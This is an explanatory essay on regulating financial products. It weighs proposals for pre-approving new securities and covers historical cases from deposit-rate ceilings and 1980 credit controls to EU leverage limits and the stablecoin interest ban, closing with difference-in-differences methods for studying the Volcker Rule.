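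Weyl and Posner apply the test to life insurance as if someone had just invented it. Suppose a parent wants her family to have $300,000 if she dies this year, and her chance of dying is 1 in 500. Without insurance she has to keep $300,000 in savings, but she could insure herself for about $600 plus the insurer's costs and use her savings for something else. The agency could estimate this benefit for a typical parent and multiply it by the number of people with dependants. Predicting how many people would bet on the lives of celebrities would be much harder, so the agency could approve life insurance provisionally, later order insurers to hand over their records, and ban the product if gambling contracts outnumbered the others. Weyl and Posner prefer to approve it at once for buyers with an insurable interest. Some abuse would remain, since companies including Wal-Mart have bought policies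 on their own employees for the tax advantages.

Weyl and Posner most want to reject the naked credit default swap. In return for a fee, the seller of a credit default swap promises to pay the value of a bond if its issuer defaults. The swap is covered if the buyer owns the bond and naked if the buyer doesn't. Weyl and Posner see little insurance value in either kind, because a worried bondholder can sell the bond and buy US Treasury bonds. But swaps are very useful for gambling. Before swaps, someone betting that General Motors would default had to borrow its bonds, sell them, buy them back later and post a lot of collateral in the meantime. A swap makes the same bet cheaper. The swap raises no new money for General Motors, and investors could already judge the risk of default by comparing the yields on its bonds and on Treasury bonds. Weyl and Posner conclude that the agency should have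 allowed covered swaps and banned naked ones.

This reasoning is weakest when the person at risk has nothing to sell. If General Motors owes a parts supplier $5 million, the supplier would lose money in a default even if it owned no bonds. A ban on naked swaps would stop it from insuring against that loss. Weyl and Posner also think the agency would probably have rejected interest-rate swaps, in which two parties exchange fixed for variable interest payments, because a firm could buy and sell the underlying assets instead. The economist John Cochrane, who attacked the proposal on his blog, saw these swaps as a cheap way for a company to change its risks without replacing all its debt.

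They think the agency would also have refused stock options, but they would now leave options alone because tax and capital rules address the main abuses and the Federal Reserve gets useful information from option prices. Regulators would never have discovered this if the agency had refused options at the start.

Cochrane objects mainly that nobody knows how to carry out the test. The FDA can run randomised trials and broadly agrees with drug companies about what counts as a cure, but economists still disagree about how much share trading is speculation, even after 400 years of it. He challenged Weyl and Posner to produce one credible estimate for an existing security. One of their own examples shows the difficulty. In 2006 a Chicago exchange listed contracts on regional house prices, which homeowners could have used to insure against a local slump. Weyl and Posner think the agency would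 have approved these contracts, but total positions reached only $612 million over the next year and a half and then shrank. Approval would have done no harm, but any forecast of large benefits or large costs would have been wrong.

### When traders disagree

The economist Alp Simsek showed in a 2013 model how a new product can add risk even when everyone trades carefully. People in the model trade to offset risks they already have and to bet against people who disagree with them about what will happen. A new asset helps them do both. If they disagree enough, the bets add more risk than the offsetting trades remove.

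Suppose a farmer will sell 100 bushels of wheat at harvest and a baker will buy 100. The standard deviation of the wheat price, a measure of its typical swing, is $1 a bushel, so each has a typical swing in income of $100. An exchange then introduces a futures contract, which fixes the harvest price in advance. Each is willing to bear the price risk on 400 bushels for every dollar of profit they expect per bushel. If both expect wheat to cost $6 at harvest, the contract trades at $6 and neither expects a profit from the contract. The farmer sells all 100 bushels to the baker in advance, and both eliminate their risk.

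Now suppose the farmer expects $6.50 and the baker expects $5.50. The contract still trades at $6. The farmer expects to make 50 cents a bushel, so he wants to gain from a rise in price on 200 bushels. He already has 100 in the field and buys the other 100 from the baker, who wants to bet on a fall. Each now has twice as much risk as before the contract existed.

| Farmer expects | Baker expects | Farmer's trade at $6 | Typical swing in each income |
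|---|---|---|---|
| No contract available | No contract available | None | $100 |
| $6.00 | $6.00 | Sells 100 bushels | $0 |
| $6.10 | $5.90 | Sells 60 bushels | $40 |
| $6.25 | $5.75 | None | $100 |
| $6.50 | $5.50 | Buys 100 bushels | $200 |

Both traders like the last trade because each expects to make $50 from it, but they can't both be right. They trade 100 bushels whether they agree completely or disagree by a dollar, so a regulator can't tell from trading volume whether the contract is removing risk or adding it. The regulator would have to check the direction and size of each trade, and whether the trader has a real stake in the price of wheat.

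Simsek also found that a hedging product can lead people to make bigger bets elsewhere. Suppose two investors disagree about a carmaker's shares but agree about the stock market as a whole, whose swings account for three-quarters of the variance in the share price. A contract on a market index lets them cancel that part. If they size their bets in inverse proportion to the variance, their positions will become four times as large, and their typical gain or loss will double. An agency would see them using the index contract only to hedge.

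According to Weyl and Posner, Simsek also applied the model to securities whose payouts would depend on the growth of national economies. Athanasoulis and Shiller had estimated that the insurance from these securities would be worth about $400 to each American. Simsek added the disagreement found among professional forecasters and calculated a loss of thousands of dollars per person. The gambling losses exceeded the insurance gains even when he assumed a tenth as much disagreement. His calculation shows how much people could lose if they all traded on their forecasts, but not how many would trade. Few people traded the house-price contracts, although opinions about house prices differed widely at the time. Weyl and Posner still call the national-income securities a close case, because the securities might help governments raise money and plan.

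Scholars also disagree about whether the farmer and baker have suffered a loss that regulators should care about. Each is better off according to their own forecast. Weyl and Posner count the extra risk as a loss, since at least one of the forecasts is wrong. They think people who enjoy gambling can go to a casino. Cochrane, writing about hedge funds that profit from naive investors, called this "a zero sum game played among grownups" and saw no social problem.

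### What pre-approval does about evasion

An ordinary ban leaves every other product legal, as the 1992 rule left structured notes legal. Weyl and Posner would make every new product illegal until the agency approved it, and courts would not enforce unapproved contracts. A firm that invented a substitute, as in Kane's cycle, would have to wait for approval before selling it.

Firms could still write one-off contracts that did the same job as a banned product. Courts would have to decide afterwards whether the parties had a genuine economic reason, and they would miss some cases. Weyl and Posner think the rule would still help, because tailor-made contracts cost more than standard ones, so fewer people would use them. Cochrane doubts that an agency could distinguish one-off contracts from new products in time. He says most new products begin as a private deal between a company and a bank.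 Other companies then copy the deal and exchanges standardise it, and people find ways to abuse it only after that. The agency would have to examine every unusual private contract or wait until a market existed.

Weyl and Posner would also exempt existing products, because reviewing them all would take too much work. Structured notes were already on the market by 1992, so an agency created that year would have left banks free to move into them, as they did. Weyl and Posner expect older products to do less harm because investors have learned how to value them, but many buyers of structured notes evidently hadn't.

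An approved product can still be dangerous if a firm holds too much of it or borrows too much to buy it. If a useful bond loses 5 percent in a bad year, a bank with $100 million of assets and $6 million of capital would lose $500,000 if it held $10 million of the bond, but $5 million, most of its capital, if it held nothing else. A fund that bought $100 million of the bond with $3 million of its own money would fail. Firms can also combine approved products into something the agency would have refused, as put-call parity allows with options and a deposit.

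The agency might also refuse too many products. Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, points out that officials get blamed when they approve something harmful but rarely when they refuse something good. Its example is Massachusetts regulators, who banned the sale of shares in Apple's initial public offering because they thought the price was too high. Weyl and Posner reply that delay does less harm in finance than in medicine, because people can already hedge most risks quite well.

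### Omarova's licensing proposal

Saule Omarova, in *License to Deal* (2012), designed a licensing scheme that covers some of these gaps. She aims to reduce systemic risk, whereas Weyl and Posner mainly want to stop speculators harming themselves and expect systemic risk to fall as a result. A bank would have to show that a complex product met a real business need that outweighed its use for speculation or regulatory arbitrage. It would also have to show that it had the capital, staff and controls to handle the product, and that the product wouldn't make the financial system unacceptably fragile.

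For example, a bank might offer a hedge fund a swap that passes on the gains and losses on a basket of shares. The bank would have to explain why the fund doesn't borrow money and buy the shares. Omarova expects the honest answer to be that the swap allows more borrowing or avoids a rule, and in that case the regulator would refuse to approve the swap.

The scheme would partly control scale, leverage and combinations. Regulators could require banks to estimate how much of a product they will sell, and to apply for approval again if they sell more. They could demand extra capital for a particular product, and a trading strategy that combines several approved products might need its own approval. The scheme is therefore partly a rule on institutions, because the same product could be legal for one bank and illegal for another.

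Omarova also thinks the division between hedging and speculation is too simple, because a trader can hedge a speculative position, and a chain of hedges can add up to a large bet. The regulator she proposes could refuse a product even if people wanted it as insurance. For example, in 2007 the investment bank Goldman Sachs sold a security designed to let a hedge fund bet against risky US mortgages. Omarova argues that a regulator could have blocked the deal because it might have destabilised the housing market, even if builders had wanted the security as protection against falling house prices.

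A regulator would struggle to make that judgement by reviewing one application at a time. If ten banks each ask to sell $5 billion of the same protection, each request may look harmless even though one crash would hit all ten. Omarova also accepts that the workload might overwhelm the agency, and suggests starting with the riskiest products or the largest firms. The nearest American precedent was much smaller, with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) receiving only fifteen new contracts from exchanges between the spring and December of 1997.

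### The US derivatives law of 2000

From 1974 to 2000, an exchange that wanted to list a futures contract needed the CFTC's approval. It had to show that commercial users of the commodity could be expected to use the contract for hedging or price discovery more than occasionally. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 allowed exchanges to certify their own contracts. It also freed most over-the-counter derivatives, which firms trade privately with each other, from this kind of control.

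The law professor Lynn Stout argued that the act removed an old and effective restraint, the courts' traditional refusal to enforce purely speculative contracts made off an exchange. In 1999 she reasoned that this refusal would deter speculators without stopping hedgers, who deal with each other repeatedly and tend to keep their promises even when courts won't enforce them. In 2011 she traced the 2008 crisis to the removal of this restraint. The timing fits her account, since Weyl and Posner report that over-the-counter derivatives grew from $95 trillion in 2000 to $592 trillion in 2008. These are face amounts, which are far larger than what the parties could lose.

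However, a $95 trillion market had formed by the time the act passed, so the old restraint can't have been very effective by then. It had been weakening for years. Weyl and Posner say courts gradually stopped treating financial contracts as illegal wagers during the twentieth century. In 1997 the CFTC began approving some futures within ten days, and in November 1999 it let exchanges list new contracts without prior approval. Omarova finds it hard to tell how strictly the CFTC had applied its test even before then. The exchanges had lobbied against approval partly because they were competing with private markets that didn't need it, which suggests that traders could avoid the approval rule by using those markets.

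Statutes and court decisions show which contracts a judge could have refused to enforce, but researchers would need a natural experiment to find out how many people avoided speculating as a result.

Some critics of product rules say the crisis had other causes. Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea*, a commentary from a US think tank, blames careless mortgage lending and the insurer AIG, which had too little capital for the risks it had taken on through derivatives. The commentary offers no data, and the AIG case could support either product bans or capital requirements. A ban on the swaps AIG sold would have prevented its losses on them, and a large enough capital requirement would have let it absorb them. The insurable interest doctrine might not have helped, because a bank that owned mortgage securities could still have insured them with AIG, however little capital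 AIG had.

### Short-term debt, subsidies and thin capital

Cochrane thinks some products need regulating or even banning, but that Weyl and Posner have picked the wrong ones. He worries about short-term debt, bank deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, and some dealings between brokers and their clients, because they can all cause runs. Suppose a firm owes 100 in overnight loans and has assets that will be worth 105 next year but would fetch only 85 today. The firm can repay all its lenders if they wait, but if they all demand their money now, the last to ask will lose a total of 15, so each lender has a reason to leave first. A test based on why people buy a product would miss this danger, because a saver who might suddenly need cash is using a bank deposit as a kind of insurance.

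Cochrane also doubts that an agency could foresee regulatory arbitrage. In the 1980s, US savings institutions were allowed to buy bonds but not shares, and some bought high-risk "junk" bonds that behaved much like shares. Weyl and Posner praise junk bonds for helping small firms to raise money and don't mention this use. Cochrane argues that if bank regulators and tax authorities can take ten years to work out how firms are using a product, an agency has no hope of predicting it. He calls this an airtight proof. But an agency can refuse a product without knowing exactly how firms would abuse it, though it would probably refuse many harmless products as well.

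He would rather remove the reason for the arbitrage. US companies can deduct interest, but not dividends, from their taxable profits. At a tax rate of 21 percent, a company that pays $10 million in interest instead of dividends saves $2.1 million in tax. The Reason Foundation adds that large banks take too much risk because they expect a rescue. Both arguments resemble Kane's preference for changing what firms want to do.

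Removing these subsidies would weaken one motive for gambling, but the farmer and the baker would still bet against each other because they disagree about the price of wheat. Weyl and Posner also think banks need capital requirements, but they argue that banks use derivatives to get around them, so product rules and capital requirements support each other. In the earlier limited-liability example, a capital requirement could also need a ban on the riskiest gambles to support it.

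### Directing credit to chosen purposes

Another argument for product rules is that governments should care about what banks finance as well as how much risk they take. Mann (2023), in *The Transformation of Financial Regulation*, finds this idea in the US banking laws of the 1930s. The Glass-Steagall provisions of 1933 limited the kinds of assets banks could buy. Limits on borrowing to buy shares, added in 1934, were meant to save credit for more productive uses. Officials at the time treated bank capital as a cushion against losses, and some thought it would free banks to take more risk. The view that capital requirements discourage risk-taking became common only in the late 1970s.

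By this standard, a rule can succeed even if banks take as much risk as before, as long as they lend to factories instead of share speculators. Mann wants a public debate about which purposes credit should serve. Her history shows what lawmakers intended, but only lending data could show whether they changed where the money went. Kane's example of a borrower who takes out a loan for a lorry and spends their own savings on shares is a reason to doubt that they did.

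Governments can also choose badly. The Reason Foundation points out that before 2008 politicians and regulators thought it was good for money to flow into housing, and that international capital rules favoured it too. An agency with the power to direct credit in 2002 might well have directed more of it into mortgages.

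## Historical cases of product rules, from deposit interest to stablecoins

The US banking law of 1933 limited both what banks could buy and what they could pay depositors. It banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and told the Federal Reserve to set maximum rates on savings accounts and fixed-term deposits. The Fed's ceilings, known as Regulation Q, hardly mattered for their first thirty years, because few banks wanted to pay more. When market interest rates rose in the late 1960s, both banks and savers had a reason to get around the ceilings.

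### Ceilings on deposit interest

Lawmakers hoped to make banks safer by limiting competition between them. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), an influential theory held that banks in the 1920s had bid too much for deposits and then bought bad securities to cover the cost. Senator Carter Glass also disliked country banks leaving spare money with big-city banks, where it financed stock speculation. National Mortgage News' *Mind Your Ps and Reg Qs* quotes a Fed economist who says another aim was to raise bank profits. In 1966, Congress added the aim of keeping money flowing into mortgages. It extended the deposit-rate ceilings to savings and loan associations, the main home lenders, but let them pay slightly more than banks.

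In 1936 banks could pay up to 2.5 percent on savings, while Treasury bills yielded less than a quarter of a percent. By 1966 bills yielded nearly 5 percent. Banks began to compete in ways the ceilings didn't cover. They gave new depositors toasters and umbrellas, provided cheque services below cost, and made it easy to move money between savings and demand accounts. Savings banks invented an interest-bearing account on which customers could write something very like a cheque.

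Large companies could do better by depositing dollars in London. Regulation Q didn't apply to Eurodollars, which are dollar deposits held outside the United States, and a bank's London branch could lend the money back to its head office in New York. In 1969 market rates rose above the ceiling on large certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term deposits of $100,000 or more. Within a year, these deposits at US banks fell from about $24 billion to $11 billion, while the banks' borrowing from their foreign branches roughly doubled to about $13 billion. Eurodollars therefore replaced roughly half of the lost money. The Fed responded that October by imposing a reserve requirement on the borrowing. In June 1970 it suspended the ceiling on large certificates with short maturities, and banks then repaid much of what they had borrowed abroad.

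Ordinary savers had to wait for money market funds, which pool investors' money, buy short-term debt and pass on the interest. The funds kept their share price at $1 and let investors write cheques, so an account felt much like a bank deposit. The fund assets below are rounded year-end figures from the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association.

| Year | Average three-month Treasury bill rate (%) | Money market fund assets ($ billion) |
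|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5 | 4 |
| 1978 | 7 | 11 |
| 1979 | 10 | 45 |
| 1980 | 11 | 76 |
| 1981 | 14 | 186 |
| 1982 | 11 | 220 |
| 1983 | 9 | 179 |
| 1984 | 10 | 234 |

A bank could pay at most 5 percent on an ordinary savings account until mid-1979, and 5.25 percent after that. In 1977 a saver had little to gain from moving to a money market fund. In 1981 someone with $10,000 could earn $525 a year at the bank, or about $1,400 in a fund earning the Treasury bill rate, before fees. The funds had existed since the early 1970s, so the timing of their growth suggests that the ceiling drove most of it.

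The fall in 1983 also suggests that the ceiling had driven money into the funds, since some of it went back to banks after a 1982 law let them offer accounts that paid market rates. But market rates were falling too, which made all such accounts less attractive, and in 1984 the funds passed their earlier peak even though banks could now compete. Some savers evidently liked the funds for other reasons or had got used to them. The ceiling probably sped up the growth of an industry that would have grown anyway.

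The ceilings did affect banks. Koch (2015), in *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters*, used records of individual banks from 1959 onwards and found that their credit growth fell sharply when the ceilings were binding. Carlson and Wheelock (2016) found that changes in the Fed's policy rate passed through more fully to other market rates after deregulation gave banks more ways to raise money. Both results imply that before deregulation, banks could replace only part of the money they lost because of the ceilings.

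Regulation Q's limits on deposit interest were meant to promote stability, but the results were poor. In late 1965 the Fed raised the ceiling for banks. Large banks then drew money away from savings and loans, and during 1966 mortgage credit became so scarce that the Fed planned emergency loans to nonbanks. The money that later moved into money market funds had no deposit insurance. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, one of the oldest, lost money on the debt of the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers and could no longer pay $1 a share. Investors rushed to leave similar funds, and the Treasury had to guarantee them. Regulation Q had helped to build the money market fund industry, though it didn't cause the run.

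Concern about fairness to small savers did more than concern about stability to end the interest ceilings. Regulators had set looser limits on large deposits because large depositors could easily go elsewhere. By 1979, President Carter was calling the system "unfair to the small saver". Congress voted in 1980 to phase out the ceilings on savings and time deposits by 1986, and sped up the phase-out in 1982. The ban on interest on demand deposits, which by then affected only businesses, lasted until 2011, when small banks still wanted to keep it.

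### Selective credit controls

The Fed announced a programme of credit controls on 14 March 1980, about two weeks before Carter signed the law phasing out the deposit ceilings. Carter had authorised the programme under a 1969 law, hoping to slow inflation. Two years earlier he had described such controls as "inefficient, inequitable and costly to administer". In *Credit Controls*, Schreft reads White House memos from the period as evidence that Carter's advisers supported controls on consumer credit for political reasons.

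The Fed asked banks to keep loan growth for the year between 6 and 9 percent, down from an annual rate of nearly 18 percent in January and February. The Fed discouraged unsecured consumer loans and loans for takeovers or speculation, and encouraged loans to farmers, small businesses, and people buying homes or cars. Lenders also had to leave money with the Fed, without interest, equal to 15 percent of any increase in their credit-card lending and certain other consumer loans. The Fed placed a similar requirement on money market funds to slow the flow of savings out of small banks. This was the next step in Kane's cycle, because the regulator was extending its control to a substitute for bank deposits.

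The requirement was too light to stop the funds from growing. A new fund earning 14 percent on only 85 percent of its assets would still return 11.9 percent overall, more than double what a savings account paid. Fund assets grew by about two-thirds over all of 1980, although the controls lasted only until the summer.

Banks had already found ways around another part of the programme, a reserve requirement on growth in the money they raised in wholesale markets. The Fed had introduced it in October 1979 at 8 percent. A bank paying 14 percent for such money could lend only 92 cents of each dollar, so each dollar it lent cost it about 15.2 percent. The chief financial officer of a large New York bank said at the time, "If someone really doesn't want to carry the extra reserves, he doesn't have to." A bank could send a borrower to its foreign affiliate and supply the affiliate with the cash,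 because the requirement applied only to Eurodollar borrowing net of what the bank's foreign branches owed it. It could also take deposits for longer than a year, or borrow from small banks that the rule exempted.

In March the Fed raised the requirement to 10 percent, lowered the amount each bank could borrow before the requirement applied, and extended it to more banks. Borrowing subject to the requirement rose from $4.0 billion to $21.2 billion within a month. Much of the increase probably came from the wider coverage, so the figure is weak evidence of whether banks borrowed less.

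Consumers reacted much more strongly than the rules required. The card and personal loans the Fed targeted came to $184 billion, less than half of consumer credit and under 5 percent of all credit, and many economists thought the measure was cosmetic. Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman at the time, later recalled in an interview reproduced in Kling's *Forgotten macroeconomic history* that the economy "fell like a rock" and that people cut up their credit cards and mailed the pieces to the president. He remembered setting the requirement to apply only if card lending passed its usual winter peak, so it would not matter for months. The original rule was instead based on the amount outstanding on 14 March, though the Fed later changed it.

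Volcker also mentioned falling sales of cars and mobile homes, but the deposit requirement exempted loans for both, so its cost can't explain that fall. People may have thought the government was asking them to stop borrowing altogether, and the Fed had to issue nine press releases in eight weeks to explain what it wanted. Interest rates were also rising, with banks' prime lending rate reaching 20 percent in April, and the economy was already in recession. Schreft thinks the controls may have deepened the recession, largely by changing consumers' mood. The Fed announced in July that it would end the programme. Some of the activity the rule left out shrank in 1980 as well, although the usual worry about product rules is that activity will move to whatever they leave out.

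Economists had long disagreed about whether controls like these reduce total credit or only change who gets it. Smith, a finance professor who reviewed the question for a Boston Fed conference in the early 1970s, wrote that one camp thought that if consumers borrowed less, someone else would borrow the money. The other thought that total spending is the sum of its parts, so cutting one part must cut the total. Smith pointed out that the first camp is completely right only if the supply of credit doesn't change with the interest rate, or if lenders have been turning away enough willing borrowers to use all the money that consumers no longer borrow.

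Suppose a control reduces consumers' demand for loans by $10 billion, which lowers interest rates. If each percentage point off the rate leads other borrowers to take $3 billion more and savers to supply $1 billion less, the rate settles 2.5 points lower. Other borrowers take an extra $7.5 billion and total credit falls by $2.5 billion, so leakage, the share of the reduction offset by other borrowing, is 75 percent. It would be 100 percent if supply were fixed, and 50 percent if other borrowers and savers responded equally. Smith believed that supply responded little when money was tight, but he found it hard to believe that total credit wouldn't fall at all. He still opposed the controls because he didn't want officials deciding which purchases people could finance.

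Ira Kaminow, an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, doubted that such controls reliably reduce spending even on the targeted goods. Consumer credit outstanding fell by half in the two years after the Fed introduced its first down-payment and repayment rules in 1941, but it was wartime, and many of the goods people would have borrowed to buy were not in the shops. Kaminow thought consumers would cut back at first and then find other ways to borrow, and that no control had lasted long enough in normal times to show how quickly. The 1980 programme didn't settle the matter either, because it lasted only a few months and much of its effect came from what people thought it meant.

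European governments used similar tools for much longer. From the end of the Second World War until the 1980s, most rich countries guided bank lending with quotas, ceilings and subsidies, usually to favour exporters, farmers and manufacturers over home buyers and consumers. A study by Ryan-Collins, Dirk Bezemer, Lu Zhang and Frank van Lerven, summarised in Ryan-Collins's *Debunking Deregulation*, found that in advanced economies between 1973 and 2005, removing credit guidance was associated with a significantly lower share of lending to non-financial firms. In many of these countries the rules kept commercial banks largely out of home mortgages until the 1980s, which suggests that a product rule can hold for decades.

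The share of bank credit going to firms fell from 60 to 40 percent over roughly this period, while total bank credit doubled relative to national income. Lending to firms therefore grew by about a third relative to national income, and all other lending tripled. Deregulation coincided more with a boom in mortgages and other household and financial lending than with a shortage of credit for business. Countries that dropped credit guidance were often freeing their financial systems in other ways too, so the association found in the study can't separate the effects of these changes.

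When the same economists looked at a wider group of countries between 2000 and 2013, they found no significant link between new credit controls and the share of lending that went to firms. They suggest that the newer controls were meant to protect financial stability rather than to help firms. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Neither this result nor the earlier one measures risk.

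### Limits on retail bets in Europe

In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, restricted two products that online brokers were selling to the public. A binary option pays a fixed sum if a price is above a certain level at a certain time, often minutes away, and nothing otherwise. A contract for difference pays the change in a price between when a customer opens the contract and when they close it, and requires only a small deposit. ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail customers from July, and from August it limited how large a contract for difference they could hold for a given deposit.

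ESMA wanted to stop customers losing money on products they didn't understand. National regulators had found that between 74 and 89 percent of retail accounts trading contracts for difference lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per customer. ESMA limited positions in these contracts to between 30 times the deposit for major currencies and twice the deposit for cryptocurrencies. Some brokers had previously offered 200 times or more. A fall of half a percent wipes out the customer's deposit when the position is 200 times as large, compared with a fall of 3.3 percent when it is 30 times as large. Brokers also had to close positions once half of the required deposit had gone, and publish the share of their customers who lost money. Customers couldn't lose more than the money in their account.

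The limit also reduces customers' trading costs. If a broker earns 0.01 percent of each position, it earns €20 on a €1,000 deposit at 200 times leverage and €3 at 30 times. A customer could keep the €200,000 position by depositing about €6,700, but many won't have that much.

The published percentage of accounts that lose money is a poor measure of whether the rule worked. Years later, many brokers still reported in their warnings that 70 to 80 percent of accounts lost money. The rule could still have helped customers a lot, because an account that loses €300 counts the same as one that loses €3,000. To know how much customers saved, a regulator would need their total losses, including losses on whatever they bought instead.

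Customers could also avoid the rule in two ways. The first was to qualify as a professional, who could still use high leverage. Under EU law a customer could ask for this status by meeting two of three conditions: frequent large trades, a portfolio above €500,000, and a year's relevant work in finance. The second was to open an account with a broker outside the EU, sometimes a company in the same group as their old one. In July 2019 ESMA warned brokers about both practices, after seeing some advertise professional status to retail customers and some promote accounts with their offshore affiliates. A move to professional status is a failure of the rule if the broker coached an ordinary customer through the form, but not necessarily if the customer is a rich and experienced trader, who may not need the protection. The number of reclassified customers doesn't show how many were of each kind.

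ESMA could impose its measures for only three months at a time. It renewed them until mid-2019, and by then most national regulators had adopted similar permanent rules. In 2021 the Dutch regulator extended leverage limits to turbos, listed products that similarly magnify exposure to a price.

Protecting a defined group of customers is a different aim from lowering systemic risk, and a rule can achieve one without the other. Brokers often take the other side of the customer's bet, so when a customer loses €1,000, the broker gains €1,000. Stopping that transfer helps the customer without making the financial system noticeably safer. Protecting customers may even add a little risk to the broker. When the Swiss franc jumped in January 2015, some customers lost far more than their deposits and couldn't pay, and the broker Alpari UK became insolvent. ESMA's rule caps customers' losses at the money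 in their account, so the broker must bear the rest. The rule also limits leverage, which makes such losses less frequent, so the two parts work better together. If only customer losses matter, it is a problem when customers move to offshore accounts, but not when a hedge fund moves into the same contracts.

### The ban on stablecoin interest

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar. The issuer backs the tokens with safe assets such as Treasury bills and earns interest on those assets. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, bars issuers from paying holders interest solely for holding, using or retaining a stablecoin. According to Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026), Congress included the ban partly because banks feared losing deposits. The ban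 restricts a competitor of the banks, whereas Regulation Q capped the interest that banks themselves could pay, and depositors moved their money to competitors.

The ban covers issuers but not the exchanges where most people buy and hold the tokens, a gap that was visible from the start. Coinbase, a large US exchange, already paid customers rewards for holding a stablecoin issued by Circle. Daodu (2026), in *What Is a Stablecoin Reward*, traces the rewards to interest on the reserves, which passes through Circle to Coinbase. In a hypothetical case, an issuer that earns $4 on $100 of reserves could pay an exchange $3 for distributing its tokens, and the exchange could pay the customer $2. The customer would earn 2 percent without receiving anything directly from the issuer. Savers who used Eurodollars and money market funds had to move to a different product, whereas stablecoin holders can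 keep the same token because only the company making the payment changes.

PYMNTS, a news site covering payments, reports that banking groups wrote to Congress in August 2025 asking it to close the loopholes by law rather than leave them to regulators. In February 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced a proposed rule in *GENIUS Act Regulations* (2026). The rule would presume that certain payments routed through an issuer's affiliates or related third parties were forbidden interest unless the issuer proved otherwise.

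The final rule of 21 October 2026 dropped the presumption. The OCC will now judge each arrangement separately, using its power to act against evasion. According to The Block's *First out the gate* (2026), an official told reporters that the earlier wording was an estimate of where evasion was likely and did not reflect an understanding of a young market. The American Bankers Association said the rule would preserve the status quo for crypto platforms. The Blockchain Association, a crypto trade group, thanked the OCC for listening.

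Accounts of what exchanges may do under the final rule conflict. Roll Call reports that exchanges can't pay customers simply for holding stablecoins. A month later, Legal 500's legal analysis, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* (2026), said the ban applies to issuers and doesn't expressly extend to interest paid by exchanges, though the exchange's relationship with the issuer matters. The legal analysis is more likely to be right, because it follows the wording of the Act and because the bankers would have had less to complain about if the rule had stopped exchanges from paying customers simply for holding stablecoins.

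As of early December 2026, the ban had not taken effect. The Act and the OCC's rule both take effect on 18 January 2027. The Federal Reserve published its own proposal in September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*). In early November, the deposit insurer (the FDIC) and the credit union supervisor were also at the proposal stage, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). By 19 November, the FDIC and the Treasury had sent rules to the White House for final approval (Keely, 2026, *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*).

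Congress has not closed the gap. A broader crypto bill, the CLARITY Act, would have told regulators to define which rewards were allowed, excluding any economically equivalent to interest on a bank deposit. This resembles defining a rule by exposure, so that rewards equivalent to interest are treated as interest. The bill would also have let regulators stop previously permitted payments if banks with less than $10 billion of assets suffered serious deposit losses. Because that clause depends on the losses themselves, it could work even if nobody had predicted the form the rewards would take. On 15 September the Senate voted 49–50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* reports that Senator-elect Andy Barr, speaking on 1 December, wanted regulators to use the bill as a blueprint. It also reports that Elizabeth Warren,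 a crypto sceptic, is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee in the next Congress.

Nobody can yet compare deposits before and after the ban, because it isn't in force. Even a large flow into stablecoins wouldn't show that banks as a group had lost the money. If a customer moves $1,000 from a small bank into a stablecoin and the issuer buys a Treasury bill with it, the seller of the bill receives $1,000 and may well deposit it in another bank. Total deposits may hardly change, but the small bank has less to lend locally, which is the harm the banking groups complain about. Figures for community banks alone would be a better test of that complaint than figures for stablecoins, though they wouldn't measure the effect on the system as a whole.

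### What case histories leave out

Case histories can show directly how people get around a rule and how quickly. For example, banks avoided a requirement that applied only in New York by booking loans in London. The cases also suggest why avoidance can take thirty years or a few months. Regulation Q's caps on deposit interest didn't constrain banks until market rates rose above them. Large banks with London branches could then respond within a year, while small savers had to wait for someone to create and advertise a new kind of fund. Stablecoin exchanges were paying rewards before the ban became law, so they needed no time to find a workaround.

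Historical cases are a poor guide to how often product rules succeed, because people are more likely to remember the rules that failed. Suppose regulators make 100 product rules and firms substantially evade 30 of them. If historians write about 80 percent of the evaded rules but only 10 percent of the others, they will produce 24 histories of evasion and 7 of compliance. A reader would conclude that firms evade about three-quarters of product rules, when the true figure is 30 percent. The four cases here have the same bias, since each is well known partly because of efforts to avoid the rule. A rule that nobody fights over isn't necessarily a success, though. Regulation Q caused little conflict in 1955 because it wasn't stopping anyone from doing what they wanted.

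To estimate the success rate, researchers would have to list a class of rules before knowing how they turned out and then follow every one. They would still need to work out what would have happened without each rule. The same question arises with money market funds, which passed their old peak in 1984. A natural experiment can help answer it, such as the one created by the Volcker Rule, which barred US banks from most trading for their own profit.

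## Studies that follow the restricted bank

The Volcker Rule affected US banks with large trading businesses far more than banks that mainly took deposits and made local loans, which barely had to change. Economists can compare the two groups before and after the rule, using the less affected banks to estimate what the others would have done without it, a method called difference-in-differences.

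Suppose trading assets fall from 12 to 8 percent of total assets at the affected banks and from 3 to 2 percent at the others. The affected banks cut by 4 percentage points, but the others cut by 1 point with little pressure from the rule, so the estimated effect is 3 points. With many banks and many quarters, researchers usually estimate an equation like this:

$$Y_{bt}=\alpha_b+\gamma_t+\beta\,(\text{Exposure}_b\times\text{Post}_t)+\varepsilon_{bt}$$

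Y is the outcome at bank b in quarter t. The α term accounts for lasting differences between banks, γ accounts for anything that affects every bank at once, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Post is 1 after the rule and 0 before it, so β measures how much more the outcome changed at banks with greater exposure to the rule.

Studies can measure a rule's effect on the restricted business or on the bank's total risk. A common measure of total risk is the z-score, which is the sum of the bank's return on assets and its ratio of capital to assets, divided by the volatility of its return. A bank with a return of 1 percent, capital of 9 percent and volatility of 2 percent has a z-score of 5, meaning that its return would have to fall five standard deviations below normal to wipe out its capital. If a rule cuts trading assets but leaves the z-score where it would have been without the rule, it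 has shrunk the restricted business without lowering the bank's total risk by this measure.

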